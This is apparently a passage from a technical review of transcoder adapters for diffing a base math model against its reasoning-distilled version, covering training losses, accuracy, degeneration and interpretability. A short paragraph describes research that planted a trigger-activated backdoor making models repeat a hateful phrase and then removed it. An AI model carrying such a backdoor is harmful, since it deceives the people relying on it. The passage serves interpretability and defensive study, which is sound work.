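Hu and colleagues introduced the transcoder adapter in February 2026. It reads the input to an MLP, which gives it context that a diff-SAE lacks. At each layer, an adapter runs beside the base model's MLP and learns an output that, when added to the base MLP's output, matches the output of the fine-tuned MLP. Each adapter feature therefore links a condition on an MLP's input to a change in that MLP's output.

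### The replacement model

For an input $x$ to the MLP at layer $\ell$, the adapter computes

$$a^\ell(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\,x + b_{\text{enc}}^\ell), \qquad T^\ell(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^\ell\,a^\ell(x) + b_{\text{dec}}^\ell .$$

These are the equations of an ordinary transcoder. Dunefsky and colleagues trained theirs to imitate the whole MLP, whereas an adapter has an easier target:

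$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}^\ell(x) + T^\ell(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{tuned}}^\ell(x).$$

Both MLPs receive the same $x$, so the adapter has to supply only the changed computation. The base MLP already accounts for the part of the output change that comes from a changed input. If fine-tuning had not changed an MLP's weights, the ideal adapter for that layer would output zero, however much the MLP's input had changed.

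Hu and colleagues use adapters at every layer at once. They start from the fine-tuned model, put the base model's MLP back into each layer with an adapter beside it, and call the result the replacement model. Each of its layers computes

$$\hat h'_\ell = \hat h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_{\text{tuned}}^\ell(\hat h_{\ell-1}),$$

$$\hat h_\ell = \hat h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}^\ell(\hat h'_\ell) + T^\ell(\hat h'_\ell).$$

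The hats distinguish the replacement model's hidden states (its residual stream after each step) from the fine-tuned model's, $h_\ell$. For example, suppose the hidden state is a single number. A layer receives 2.0, and attention adds 0.5 to give 2.5. The base MLP then adds 1.0, whereas the fine-tuned MLP would add 1.3. A perfect adapter adds the missing 0.3, so the layer outputs 3.8.

Training adjusts only the adapters. The attention blocks and the embeddings, which are the tokens' starting vectors, come from the fine-tuned model and stay fixed. Without its adapters, the replacement model would be the hybrid model that Hu and colleagues use as a baseline. The adapters therefore isolate changes to the MLPs but leave every other change unexplained. For example, if fine-tuning made an attention head attend to the user's question, the replacement model would already include that change, and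 no adapter feature would describe it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and consider extending the method to attention an open problem.

Training also does not guarantee the approximation above, because none of the losses directly compares the two MLPs on the same input. The losses compare the replacement model with the fine-tuned model as each processes the text, and by layer 10 their hidden states may differ slightly. An adapter can then reduce the loss by correcting an earlier adapter's mistake, even though the correction is unrelated to what fine-tuning changed. Several of the losses help limit this.

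### Matching the output and the hidden states

The most direct loss compares next-token predictions, with the fine-tuned model's distribution as the reference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \text{KL}\!\left(y_{\text{tuned}} \,\middle\|\, \hat y\right).$$

This loss alone would allow the adapters to assign the wrong changes to individual layers. Suppose a two-layer model has a residual stream that is a single number, and only its final value affects the output. Fine-tuning makes the first MLP add 0.4 more and the second add 0.2 more, a total of 0.6. Adapters that add 0.1 and 0.5 reach the same total, so the output loss is zero even though neither adapter matches the change in its MLP.

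Hu and colleagues therefore also penalise errors in the hidden states along the way:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NMSE}} = \sum_{\ell} \frac{\|\hat h_\ell - h_\ell\|_2^2}{\|h_\ell\|_2^2}.$$

In the two-layer example, the hidden state after the first layer is 0.3 too low, which this loss penalises. Activations can be much larger in some layers than in others, and without the division, the layers with the largest activations would dominate training. With the division, an error of length 1 adds 0.01 to the loss if the correct vector has length 10, but only 0.0001 if it has length 100.

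Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found drawbacks to training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on either reconstruction error or output error alone. They inserted SAEs at one layer of GPT-2 Small and compared three that preserved the model's predictions about equally well. An ordinary SAE, trained to reconstruct activations, needed an average of 69 active features per token. One trained only to preserve the output needed 28, but the activations in later layers were much further from the originals, so the model may have reached similar predictions through different computations. A third, trained to preserve both the output and the activations in later layers, needed 37 and kept the activations in the last layers about as close to the originals as the ordinary SAE did.

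### The bridging losses

Normalised error weights every direction of the hidden state equally, but later layers may be very sensitive to some directions and unaffected by others. If the correct hidden state is $(100, 1)$ and the replacement model produces $(100, 0)$, the normalised error is only about 0.0001, but later layers that depend mainly on the second number have lost the information they need. The output loss may not reveal the problem either, because a later adapter can learn to restore the missing part.

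The bridging losses test whether the two models' layers are interchangeable. Hu and colleagues run one model up to some layer, pass its hidden state to the other model, and let that model finish. Let $M^\ell$ be a layer of the fine-tuned model and $\hat M^\ell$ the corresponding layer of the replacement model. With $r$ for the replacement model and $t$ for the fine-tuned (target) model, the losses are

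$$\mathcal{L}_{r \to t} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \text{KL}\!\left(y_{\text{tuned}} \,\middle\|\, (M^L \circ \cdots \circ M^{\ell+1})(\hat h_\ell)\right),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{t \to r} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \text{KL}\!\left(y_{\text{tuned}} \,\middle\|\, (\hat M^L \circ \cdots \circ \hat M^{\ell+1})(h_\ell)\right).$$

The small circles mean that the layers run one after another, starting with layer $\ell+1$. In the two-layer example, passing the replacement model's state to the fine-tuned second layer gives a total change of 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, which is too small because the second adapter's correction is missing. Passing the fine-tuned model's state to the replacement second layer gives 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, which is too large because the second adapter corrects an error that isn't there. The correct total is 0.6, so a later adapter that compensates for an earlier one incurs a loss in both directions.

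The idea comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at OpenAI trained a transformer with nearly all its weights set to zero as a readable stand-in for an ordinary one. The two models represented information differently, so the researchers also had to train small modules to translate between their activations. The replacement model needs no such modules because it keeps the fine-tuned model's attention blocks and output step and learns to produce the same hidden states.

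Ideally, the replacement layers would work in any combination with the fine-tuned ones. With 28 layers, there are $2^{28}$ combinations, or about 268 million. Gao and colleagues call the bridging losses a first-order approximation because they cover only the 54 combinations that switch from one model to the other once. Computing both losses at every switching point would still mean running 756 extra layers for each training text. Hu and colleagues instead pick one switching point at random at each training step, which takes 27 extra layers on average. Over many steps, this gives the right average loss across layers.

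An adapter trained without the bridging losses still had very low normalised error, but the KL divergence rose when its layers were put into part of the fine-tuned model. The increase was largest when they replaced the model's final layers, where they receive the fine-tuned model's own hidden states. During training, these late adapter layers had only received states produced by earlier adapter layers, so they may have come to depend on those layers' particular errors.

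### Keeping the adapter sparse

With only these four losses, each adapter would be an extra MLP with thousands of neurons, many of them active on every token, and no easier to read than the original. A fifth loss encourages sparsity:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_i a_i^\ell\, \|d_i^\ell\|_2 ,$$

where $d_i^\ell$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$. As in a crosscoder, this is an L1 penalty weighted by decoder length. The full loss is

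$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{NMSE}} + \mathcal{L}_{r \to t} + \mathcal{L}_{t \to r} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} .$$

The first four terms have equal weight, and only $\lambda$ varies. Hu and colleagues trained adapters with five values of $\lambda$ between 0.0001 and 0.01, and obtained L0 values of about 0.1, 0.4, 1.4, 4.3 and 10.3 per layer. The names of the released files pair the smallest coefficient with the lowest L0. A larger sparsity penalty should leave fewer features active, so the coefficients in the names are probably reversed, and it is safer to identify each adapter by its L0.

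An adapter has no decoder vector for the base model, because the real base MLP runs alongside it. Complete Shrinkage therefore cannot make a concept the base model already had look new, as it can in a crosscoder. The sparsity penalty can still make the adapter understate a change or leave out a weak one. Hu and colleagues expect adapters to improve with newer SAE techniques, including activation functions that avoid much of this shrinkage and extra losses that keep features from becoming permanently inactive.

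### The training data

The two models are Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and each of their 28 layers gets an adapter with 8,192 features. The training set contains 50,000 worked solutions from the public collection OpenThoughts3, averaging about 7,500 tokens each and totaling about 380 million. About 71% of the collection is mathematics, 21% is code and 8% is science. Hu and colleagues left out texts of 10,000 tokens or more, although the collection includes some of up to 16,384. They trained on one text at a time and set aside another 5,000 texts for studying the features.

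These texts come from QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from the Qwen team, whereas DeepSeek used samples from R1 for fine-tuning. The adapters therefore learn to match the fine-tuned model's predictions on another model's reasoning. They may miss changes that matter mainly on text in R1's style, and Hu and colleagues expect the mismatch to cause some loss of accuracy. Changes that appear only outside technical subjects, such as in responses to requests for personal advice, had little chance to affect the adapters' training.

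### One changed neuron, described in two ways

A small constructed example shows what the sparsity penalty does to the description of a change. An MLP neuron reads the direction $(1, 0)$ before fine-tuning and $(0.8, 0.6)$ afterwards, and it writes the same vector $v$, of length 1, in both cases. With ReLU, its output is

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1)\,v \ \text{ before}, \qquad \text{ReLU}(0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2)\,v \ \text{ after.}$$

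On the input $(1, 1)$, the output rises from 1 to 1.4 times $v$, so the adapter should add $0.4v$.

Two features can reproduce the change exactly for every input. One copies the new neuron by reading $(0.8, 0.6)$ and writing $v$, and the other cancels the old neuron by reading $(1, 0)$ and writing $-v$. Hu and colleagues use the same method in their experiments to suppress a feature, adding another with the same encoder and a negated decoder.

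This solution mirrors the change in the weights, but it is expensive. On $(1, 1)$, the features fire at 1.4 and 1, for a penalty of 2.4 before multiplying by $\lambda$. A single feature that reads the difference between the two directions, $(-0.2, 0.6)$, and writes $v$ also gives the right answer there, with a penalty of only 0.4. On other inputs, the cheaper feature may be wrong:

| Input | Old neuron | New neuron | True change | Single feature |
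|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.8 |

On $(1, 0)$, the fine-tuned neuron is weaker than before, but the single feature is off, so it can't subtract anything. The adapter could correct this with a second feature that reads $(0.2, -0.6)$ and writes $-v$. The two features would never be active at the same time, and together they would match the change wherever both versions of the neuron are active. The penalty on $(1, 0)$ would be 0.2, compared with 1.8 for the exact solution.

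The adapter would still be wrong on $(-1, 1)$, where it adds $0.8v$ even though neither version of the neuron fires. If the training texts rarely produce such inputs, the error will barely affect the losses, and training will favour the sparser description. An investigator who then reads the feature would conclude that fine-tuning created a neuron that responds to the second number and is inhibited by the first, though neither model contains such a neuron. A sparse feature can thus match how fine-tuning changed the MLP's output on the texts used to train the adapter without matching how the weights changed.

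In the real models, the adapter could not copy the weight change exactly even if the penalty allowed it. Hugging Face's *Qwen2.5-Math-7B / config.json*, the base model's settings file on a site where developers share models, lists 18,944 neurons for each MLP. Giving every neuron one feature to copy its new version and another to cancel the old would take 37,888 features per layer, and the adapter has 8,192. The neurons are also more complicated than the one in the example. The MLPs are gated, which means that each neuron reads its input along two directions and multiplies the results:

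$$\text{neuron}_i = \sigma(w_i^{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_i^{\text{up}} \cdot x).$$

Here $\sigma$ is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that when such a neuron is strongly active, it responds mainly to one direction, which is $w_i^{\text{up}} + w_i^{\text{gate}}$ if its value is positive and $w_i^{\text{up}} - w_i^{\text{gate}}$ if it is negative. ReLU features can therefore approximate the neuron, but only roughly.

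Their experiments suggest that ordinary transcoders, at least, can match an MLP's output without matching its mechanism. In one transcoder with about 32,000 features, 8,100 closely matched a single neuron, and 7,600 of those appeared again when they trained a second transcoder from a different random start. Only about 2,200 of the other 24,000 or so reappeared. The features that didn't match a neuron also failed to match the MLP's Jacobian, which describes how its output responds to small changes in the input. The single feature in the table has the same fault. It is off on $(1, 0)$, so it doesn't respond to a small change in the input, although the true change in the MLP would.

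Shabalin and Piotrowski's results are a reason not to assume that an adapter feature must exist as a part of the fine-tuned model. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not study adapters, though, which have a different target and extra losses. Training the same adapter twice and checking which features recur would be a simple test of how much a description depends on chance.

### Sparse in use, but not small

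With an L0 of 1.4 per layer, the 28 adapters together have

$$28 \times 1.4 \approx 39$$

active features per token, out of 229,376 in total, or about one in 5,900. To explain a single prediction, an investigator can start from a few dozen features at each token and ignore the rest.

The adapters themselves are large. Each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, and in these models each vector has 3,584 entries. Leaving out the biases, which add very little, the number of parameters (trained weights) is

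$$28 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \times 3{,}584 \approx 1.64 \text{ billion}.$$

This matches the listing for Hu's released checkpoints, where the 7-billion-parameter model has about 9 billion parameters with its adapters. Hu has also released adapters for QwQ-32B, which bring that model to 44 billion parameters.

The base model's MLPs have three matrices per layer and 5.7 billion parameters in total. The adapters use more than a quarter as many parameters to describe only the change, so they don't compress it much, and their 229,376 features are too many to read by hand. The benefit is that the adapters' parameters are grouped into features, and only a few features matter for any one token.

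### What each module takes in and predicts

Crosscoders, diff-SAEs and adapters all produce a list of sparse features, but the features describe different things.

| Module | Takes in | Predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | Both models' activations at the same layer and token | Both activations in full |
| Diff-SAE | The fine-tuned activation minus the base activation | The same difference |
| Transcoder adapter | The input to one MLP | What to add to the base MLP's output to match the fine-tuned MLP |

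A crosscoder or diff-SAE at layer 13 also picks up changes inherited from earlier layers, such as the effect of an MLP that fine-tuning altered in layer 2. With adapters, the feature should appear at layer 2, and the adapter at layer 13 should add nothing. Crosscoders and diff-SAEs have the advantage for changes in attention because they can pick up the effect as soon as it reaches the residual stream, whereas adapters use the fine-tuned attention without modeling how it changed.

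An adapter feature is computed from the MLP's input, so it can also respond differently to two texts that have the same activation difference and therefore the same diff-SAE description.

By design, every adapter feature describes a change, so a researcher doesn't have to use the lengths of feature vectors to separate shared features from exclusive ones. But the adapters don't provide a dictionary of the features the models share. An adapter feature may also respond to a concept the base model already represented, since only the MLP's response to that concept has to be new.

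A single change may also be spread over several adapters. Lindsey and colleagues note that neighbouring layers work almost in parallel, because each adds its output to the same running sum. A model may therefore, they note, split one computation between these layers. Each adapter writes only to its own layer, so it would capture only that layer's share of the change. A single crosscoder feature can read from and write to several layers, and Hu and colleagues suggest a cross-layer design for adapters as future work.

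The replacement model is a complete language model that can write its own text, so researchers can test it by giving it a mathematics problem and comparing its whole answer with the fine-tuned model's. Researchers can't test a crosscoder this way, because it needs both models' activations on a text before it can reconstruct either.

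## How closely sparse adapters reproduce the fine-tuned model

Replacing the MLPs in all 28 layers at once with approximations is a harder test than inserting a crosscoder's or diff-SAE's output at a single layer. Hu and colleagues measured how often the resulting model's next-token predictions matched the fine-tuned model's, how close its hidden states were to the fine-tuned model's, and how well it solved problems when it had to generate thousands of tokens by itself.

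### Three reference points

Much of any text is easy to predict, so even models with very different abilities agree on most tokens. The base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, serves as the baseline for agreement without any fine-tuning.

The hybrid model is the replacement model without its adapters, so it shows what the changes outside the MLPs achieve alone. If it already reasoned like the fine-tuned model, the adapters would have little left to explain. To check whether the hybrid was failing only because its parts fitted together badly, the researchers retrained its normalisation parameters, which rescale the vector before each block. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose only from 29.4% to 29.9%. Putting worked examples in the prompt reduced the average to about 15%.

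The third comparison estimates how much accuracy the adapters lose by learning from QwQ-32B's text instead of R1's. Hu and colleagues trained the hybrid's MLP weights directly, with no sparsity penalty, to match the fine-tuned model's predictions. The result serves as an upper limit on the adapters' accuracy, because any remaining error cannot come from sparsity.

This ceiling is only an estimate. The fine-tuned model's own MLP weights would give perfect agreement, so the remaining error comes from the data and from imperfect training. The lowest of the four learning rates tested worked best, and a lower one might have reduced the error further.

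### Next-token predictions

The researchers ran each model on five million tokens generated by the fine-tuned model. They measured top-1 error, the share of positions where a model's most likely next token differs from the fine-tuned model's.

| Model | Top-1 error | Distance closed from hybrid to ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% | – |
| Hybrid model | 28.5% | 0% |
| Adapters, L0 of 0.1 | 13.6% | about 75% |
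| Adapters, L0 of 10 | 9.2% | about 97% |
| MLP ceiling | 8.5% | 100% |

The last column shows each model's improvement over the hybrid, divided by the 20-point gap between the hybrid and the ceiling. For the sparsest adapters, this is (28.5 − 13.6) / 20.0. If the gap is measured from the hybrid to perfect agreement instead, the sparsest adapters close 52% of it and the densest close 68%. KL divergence followed the same pattern as top-1 error.

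An L0 of 0.1 per layer means about three active features per token across the whole model, which is very few for such a large improvement. But each adapter also has a decoder bias, a constant vector it adds whether or not any feature is active. At this L0, at least 90% of the adapter outputs consist of the bias alone. The biases may therefore account for part of the improvement, and that part could not be interpreted as features. An adapter with only biases would be a useful comparison.

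Top-1 error also treats all disagreements alike. Predicting "so" where the fine-tuned model gives "then" a slightly higher probability counts the same as predicting the wrong number. And because the models process finished text, a wrong prediction doesn't affect their later input.

### Hidden states and mixed models

The adapters' hidden states were closer to the fine-tuned model's than the base and hybrid models' hidden states were. Since squared error doesn't measure whether later layers can use a hidden state, Hu and colleagues also built mixed models, in which adapter layers replaced the fine-tuned model's first $k$ layers, its last $k$ layers or a single layer. They then measured the KL divergence of each mixed model's output from the fine-tuned model's.

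For the adapter with an L0 of 1.4, every mixture came closer to the fine-tuned model than the full replacement model did. The divergence also fell steadily as the mixture included more fine-tuned layers. This is good evidence that later adapters are not simply cancelling the errors of earlier ones.

Replacing a single middle layer is more informative than replacing the first or last $k$ layers, which is not a fully independent test because the bridging losses trained the adapters on those mixtures. If only layer 10 uses an adapter, that layer receives the same hidden state as in the fine-tuned model and has the same attention block. Any change in the final output must then come from the difference in output between the fine-tuned MLP and the base MLP plus its adapter on identical input, which the training losses never measure directly.

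The adapter trained without bridging losses shows why these tests are needed, because its hidden-state error stayed very low while its mixtures diverged substantially more from the fine-tuned model, especially when it replaced the final layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar mismatch in Gemma 3 4B. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and passed the result through a trained linear map. This preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately. Adding further trained terms improved the reconstruction but not the predictions.

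Hu and colleagues also checked whether features fire on the same text in the replacement model and the fine-tuned model. If a feature was active on 2% of inputs in the replacement model, for example, they computed it from the fine-tuned model's hidden states and took the 2% of inputs where it was strongest. These inputs overlapped with the original 2% much more than inputs chosen the same way from the base model's hidden states did. The features therefore depend partly on states that arise only after fine-tuning, though changes in attention may have produced some of those states.

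### Reasoning benchmarks

When the replacement model writes its own answer, it has to continue from any mistakes it makes. The researchers tested the model's own answers on four benchmarks: MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems), AMC23 (40 problems from a US school competition), AIME25 (30 harder problems from a later round of that competition) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). The models attempted each AMC23 and AIME25 problem ten times and each GPQA question three times.

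The adapters typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy that reasoning fine-tuning added. Denser adapters did slightly better. The MLP ceiling fell short by a similar amount, so Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap mainly to the training data. On AIME25, the adapter with an L0 of 1.4 scored 26%, while the hybrid scored 5%.

The adapters also matched the length of the fine-tuned model's responses, which ranged from about 4,000 tokens on MATH500 to about 13,000 on AIME25. The hybrid averaged 999 and 1,677 tokens on those two benchmarks. The adapters' responses lengthened on the same benchmarks as the fine-tuned model's, so the adapters seem to have learned more than to produce longer responses in general.

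Some of the recovered accuracy may come from attention. The recovered share is measured from the base model, and the hybrid, which has no adapters, was already moderately more accurate than the base model on some of the mathematics benchmarks. For example, if the base model scored 40%, the hybrid 50%, the replacement model 70% and the fine-tuned model 80%, the replacement model would have recovered 75% of the gain, but a third of that would already be present in the hybrid.

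### Text that breaks down

Language models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves, and the replacement models did so much more often than the fine-tuned model. To detect this, Hu and colleagues moved a window of 200 tokens along each response and looked for the most common sequence of one to five tokens. If repetitions of one sequence filled more than a quarter of the window, they classed it as degenerate. A four-token phrase that appears 13 times would exceed this threshold, because it fills 52 of the 200 tokens.

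| Model | Degenerate responses, AIME25 | Average over four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0% | 0.2% |
| MLP ceiling | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Adapters, L0 of 10.3 | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Adapters, L0 of 1.4 | 17.7% | 8.3% |
| Adapters, L0 of 0.1 | 26.7% | 12.0% |
| Hybrid model | 44.3% | 31.6% |

The densest adapters almost match the ceiling on top-1 error, but the text they generate breaks down nearly three times as often. Small differences in prediction evidently matter more when a model's own output is fed back to it as input.

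The researchers cut each degenerate response at the start of the first degenerate window, then looked for an answer only in the text before the cut and counted only that text towards the response length. A degenerate response could therefore still count as correct if it gave its answer before it started looping, but otherwise it would usually count as wrong.

Without this rule, a looping response could have continued to the limit of 32,768 tokens. Because 17.7% of AIME25 responses were affected, this could have added thousands of tokens to the average length. The close match in length therefore holds only for the text before any looping starts. Hu and colleagues reasonably point out that a company deploying such a model could stop repetitive responses in the same way, but the results then describe the replacement model together with a repetition detector.

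Accuracy varied much less between adapters than the rate of degeneration did. The researchers suggest responses tend to break down on questions the model would have got wrong anyway. Results across benchmarks give this some support. For the adapter with an L0 of 1.4, only 2.4% of MATH500 responses degenerated. AIME25 responses are about three times as long, but at the same rate per token only about 8% of them would have degenerated, less than half the actual figure. The difficulty of the AIME25 problems probably explains some of the rest. A more direct test would be to check how often the fine-tuned model solves the questions on which the adapters break down.

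The same rule makes the hybrid's results harder to interpret. Nearly half of its AIME25 responses ended in repetition, and the researchers cut these off, which partly explains why its responses look short. Its 21.2% accuracy on GPQA Diamond is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The hybrid may therefore be partly broken, so its low scores don't necessarily show how a working model would perform with only its attention and embeddings fine-tuned.

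### Why the hybrid's failure doesn't rule out attention

The replacement model uses the fine-tuned attention blocks directly, and no adapter feature explains them. Hu and colleagues conclude from the hybrid that changes to attention and embeddings are not enough to produce the reasoning behaviour. Their evidence supports this, but those changes could still be necessary, and they clearly affect the model's predictions, since the hybrid's top-1 error is 10.7 points lower than the base model's.

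Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's score from 30% to 60%, but the gain requires both the new attention blocks and the new MLPs. A hybrid with new attention and old MLPs would still score 30%, which would make the MLPs look responsible for the whole gain. The opposite hybrid would also score 30%, which would make attention look responsible.

Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, tried the opposite kind of swap on smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter models from the same two families. When they put only the fine-tuned MLPs into the base model, it wrote nonsense and solved none of the AIME 2024 problems. When they put in only the fine-tuned output projections, the matrices that turn each attention block's result into its update to the residual stream, accuracy rose from 6.7% to 20.0%, compared with 23.3% for the fully fine-tuned model. The test has only 30 problems,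 so the gain amounts to four more correct answers.

At seven billion parameters, the size that Hu and colleagues studied, the output projections lengthened answers but no longer made them more accurate. Shao and Wu suspected that the two models' normalisation parameters had become incompatible, but copying those as well did not help. Hu and colleagues retrained the normalisation parameters in the hybrid, which also had little effect.

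Copying weights between finished models shows only whether the parts still work together. To test whether a model could learn to reason through changes to attention alone, Shao and Wu trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples while keeping its MLPs fixed. They trained only the attention output projections, the embeddings, the normalisation parameters and the final layer that scores tokens. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 36.7%, the same as with full fine-tuning. The restricted training achieved about three quarters of the full gain on MATH500, but only about a third on GPQA Diamond.

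Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, used the same base model and a similar set of 1,000 examples, but allowed very small changes to both the attention and MLP matrices. These changes recovered 73% to 90% of the benchmark gains from full fine-tuning. Removing all the attention changes lowered accuracy but kept it above the base model's. Removing the MLP changes lowered accuracy much more, to below the base model's on one of the three benchmarks.

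The two experiments are consistent if different sets of weight changes can produce reasoning. Training can put much of the change into attention when the MLPs are fixed. If training can change both attention and the MLPs, the model may come to depend heavily on its changed MLPs. DeepSeek's model may depend on its MLPs in this way, which would explain why the hybrid failed.

Other studies suggest that changes to attention affect how fine-tuned models behave. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes attention heads, the separate units within an attention block, that become active only after a small Qwen model learns from reasoning examples. Switching off selected new heads lowered the model's benchmark scores, although not all of the new heads were useful. *Function vectors as a model diffing tool*, an exploratory forum post, reports that a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice became safe when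 17 of its attention heads were replaced with those from its base model. Copying the fine-tuned heads into the base model did not make it unsafe. If this result holds, those heads are necessary but not sufficient for the bad advice, and transcoder adapters trained on that model would leave the heads unexplained.

A change in attention can also look like a change in the MLPs. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (Zuo, Huang and Wang, 2026) fine-tuned only the attention weights in Qwen2.5-0.5B, then intervened on the output of each block. The MLPs accounted for 58.4% of the measured effect, even with unchanged weights, because their inputs were different. Adapters should avoid attributing the change to the MLPs, since an MLP with unchanged weights needs no correction.

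### Extending adapters to attention and other models

Nobody appears to have published an adapter for changes in attention, and there is a structural reason why it would be harder to build. An adapter can predict an MLP's change from the one vector that the MLP reads, but an attention head draws on many tokens. Let $a_j$ be the weight a head gives to token $j$, and $v_j$ the vector it copies from there. The change in its output is

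$$\sum_j a_j^{\text{tuned}} v_j^{\text{tuned}} - \sum_j a_j^{\text{base}} v_j^{\text{base}} = \sum_j \left(a_j^{\text{tuned}} - a_j^{\text{base}}\right) v_j^{\text{base}} + \sum_j a_j^{\text{tuned}} \left(v_j^{\text{tuned}} - v_j^{\text{base}}\right).$$

The first sum on the right comes from a change in which tokens the head attends to, and the second from a change in what it copies from them. A module that reads one token at a time could learn how $v_j$ changes, but the attention weights $a_j$ depend on comparisons between tokens. Both changes seem to matter. Of the effect that Zuo and colleagues traced to attention, about 46% came from the parameters that determine what a head copies, and the rest from those that determine which tokens it attends to.

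A possible starting point is the module introduced in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), which replaces an attention block with thousands of heads. Only a few are active at once, and each writes along a single direction. The paper uses the module to describe one model, not the difference between two. Ordinary transcoder research has a similar gap. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) holds attention patterns fixed when tracing how features affect one another, and lists attention as future work.

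The published adapter results also cover only one pair of models. Both are small by current standards, and the fine-tuned one learned to reason through distillation, which means imitating a larger model's text. Models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, may change differently. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that steering a base model reproduced the behaviour of models trained with reinforcement learning better than that of distilled models. Its explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation teaches or substantially refines the abilities themselves. If so, adapters for the two kinds of training could need considerably different numbers and types of features.

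Some related methods have been applied to other kinds of fine-tuning. *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models* studies Gemma 2 2B and a version fine-tuned on medicine. It replaces the MLPs of both models with full transcoders, so an investigator has to compare two complete descriptions to find what changed.

Another approach makes the fine-tuning itself sparse, so that no approximation is necessary afterwards. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, modify LoRA so that its small matrices, $A$ and $B$, add the following to the output of an original weight matrix:

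$$\Delta W x = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B\,\text{TopK}_k\!\left(\text{ReLU}(A x)\right),$$

where $\alpha / r$ is a fixed scale and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest values. Each row of $A$ and its matching column of $B$ act like a transcoder feature. The researchers attach these modules to both attention and MLP matrices and train them only on the fine-tuning task. The features are therefore the entire change, and the model has no separate fine-tuned weights that they could fail to match.

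Masiak and colleagues used this method to plant a backdoor that made models repeat a hateful phrase after a trigger. They then looked for a small set of features that was necessary and sufficient for the backdoor. In Gemma 2 2B with modules in every layer, the typical set contained 3.4% of the features, compared with 41.2% for ordinary LoRA. Across the three models they tested, removing the set stopped the backdoor on at least 99.9% of new prompts. When the modules covered several layers, the model's ability to follow instructions hardly changed.

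This approach requires control over the fine-tuning, so it can't explain a finished model such as DeepSeek's. The researchers also used advance knowledge of the trigger to find the backdoor features, and they removed those features without examining whether a person could interpret them.

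## What adapter features do: the case of "wait"

An adapter that reproduces the fine-tuned model's behaviour is of little use for diffing unless people can understand its features. Hu and colleagues had language models describe and classify a sample of these features, then traced to particular features the tendency of reasoning models to stop, write "Wait" and reconsider. DeepSeek's model often does this, sometimes just after it has found the right answer.

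### How readable the features are

The researchers sampled 100 features from each layer, leaving out the rarest. GPT-4o-mini described each feature from the examples that activated it most strongly, then used the description to judge which of ten other texts, five of which activated the feature, did so. The test of the crosscoder's chat-only features worked in much the same way. The detection score is the share of correct judgements, and guessing gives 0.50.

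When the activating texts were among those that triggered the feature most strongly, adapter features averaged 0.82 to 0.84, slightly above the 0.80 for MLP neurons. When the activating texts were a random sample of all those on which the feature fires, the average fell to between 0.69 and 0.73, so about three judgements in ten were wrong. The researchers did not run this second test on neurons, so it is unclear whether adapter features also score higher than neurons on ordinary examples.

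Accuracy probably falls partly because the descriptions are based on the strongest examples. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that such descriptions are specific and fit those examples well, but miss much of what else activates the feature. Weak activations are also harder to understand even when no descriptions are involved. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports a test in which a judge has to spot the text that does not activate a feature. Accuracy was up to 20% higher with examples from the strongest tenth of activations than with examples from the weakest tenth, though it was above chance even for the weakest. A label such as "fires on contradictions" therefore describes an adapter feature fairly well at its strongest, but less well on a typical token.

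The adapter features' lead over neurons is too small to support a strong conclusion. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much such scores depend on the evaluation set-up. In the small model Pythia-160M, the average detection score ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 when only the source of the texts changed, a spread about as wide as the gap between adapter features and neurons. Hu and colleagues scored both adapter features and neurons with the same set-up, which makes their comparison fairer than one between two papers. Scores for single features are far less stable. When van der Ben and colleagues drew a new random set of examples from the same texts, the ten best-scoring features overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance.

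Detection scores can also be misleadingly low for a feature that is best understood by what it makes the model write. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, because the texts that activate it have no simple description. Many of the features behind "Wait" are similar, and a researcher can recognise them more easily by the words they promote.

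### What the features respond to

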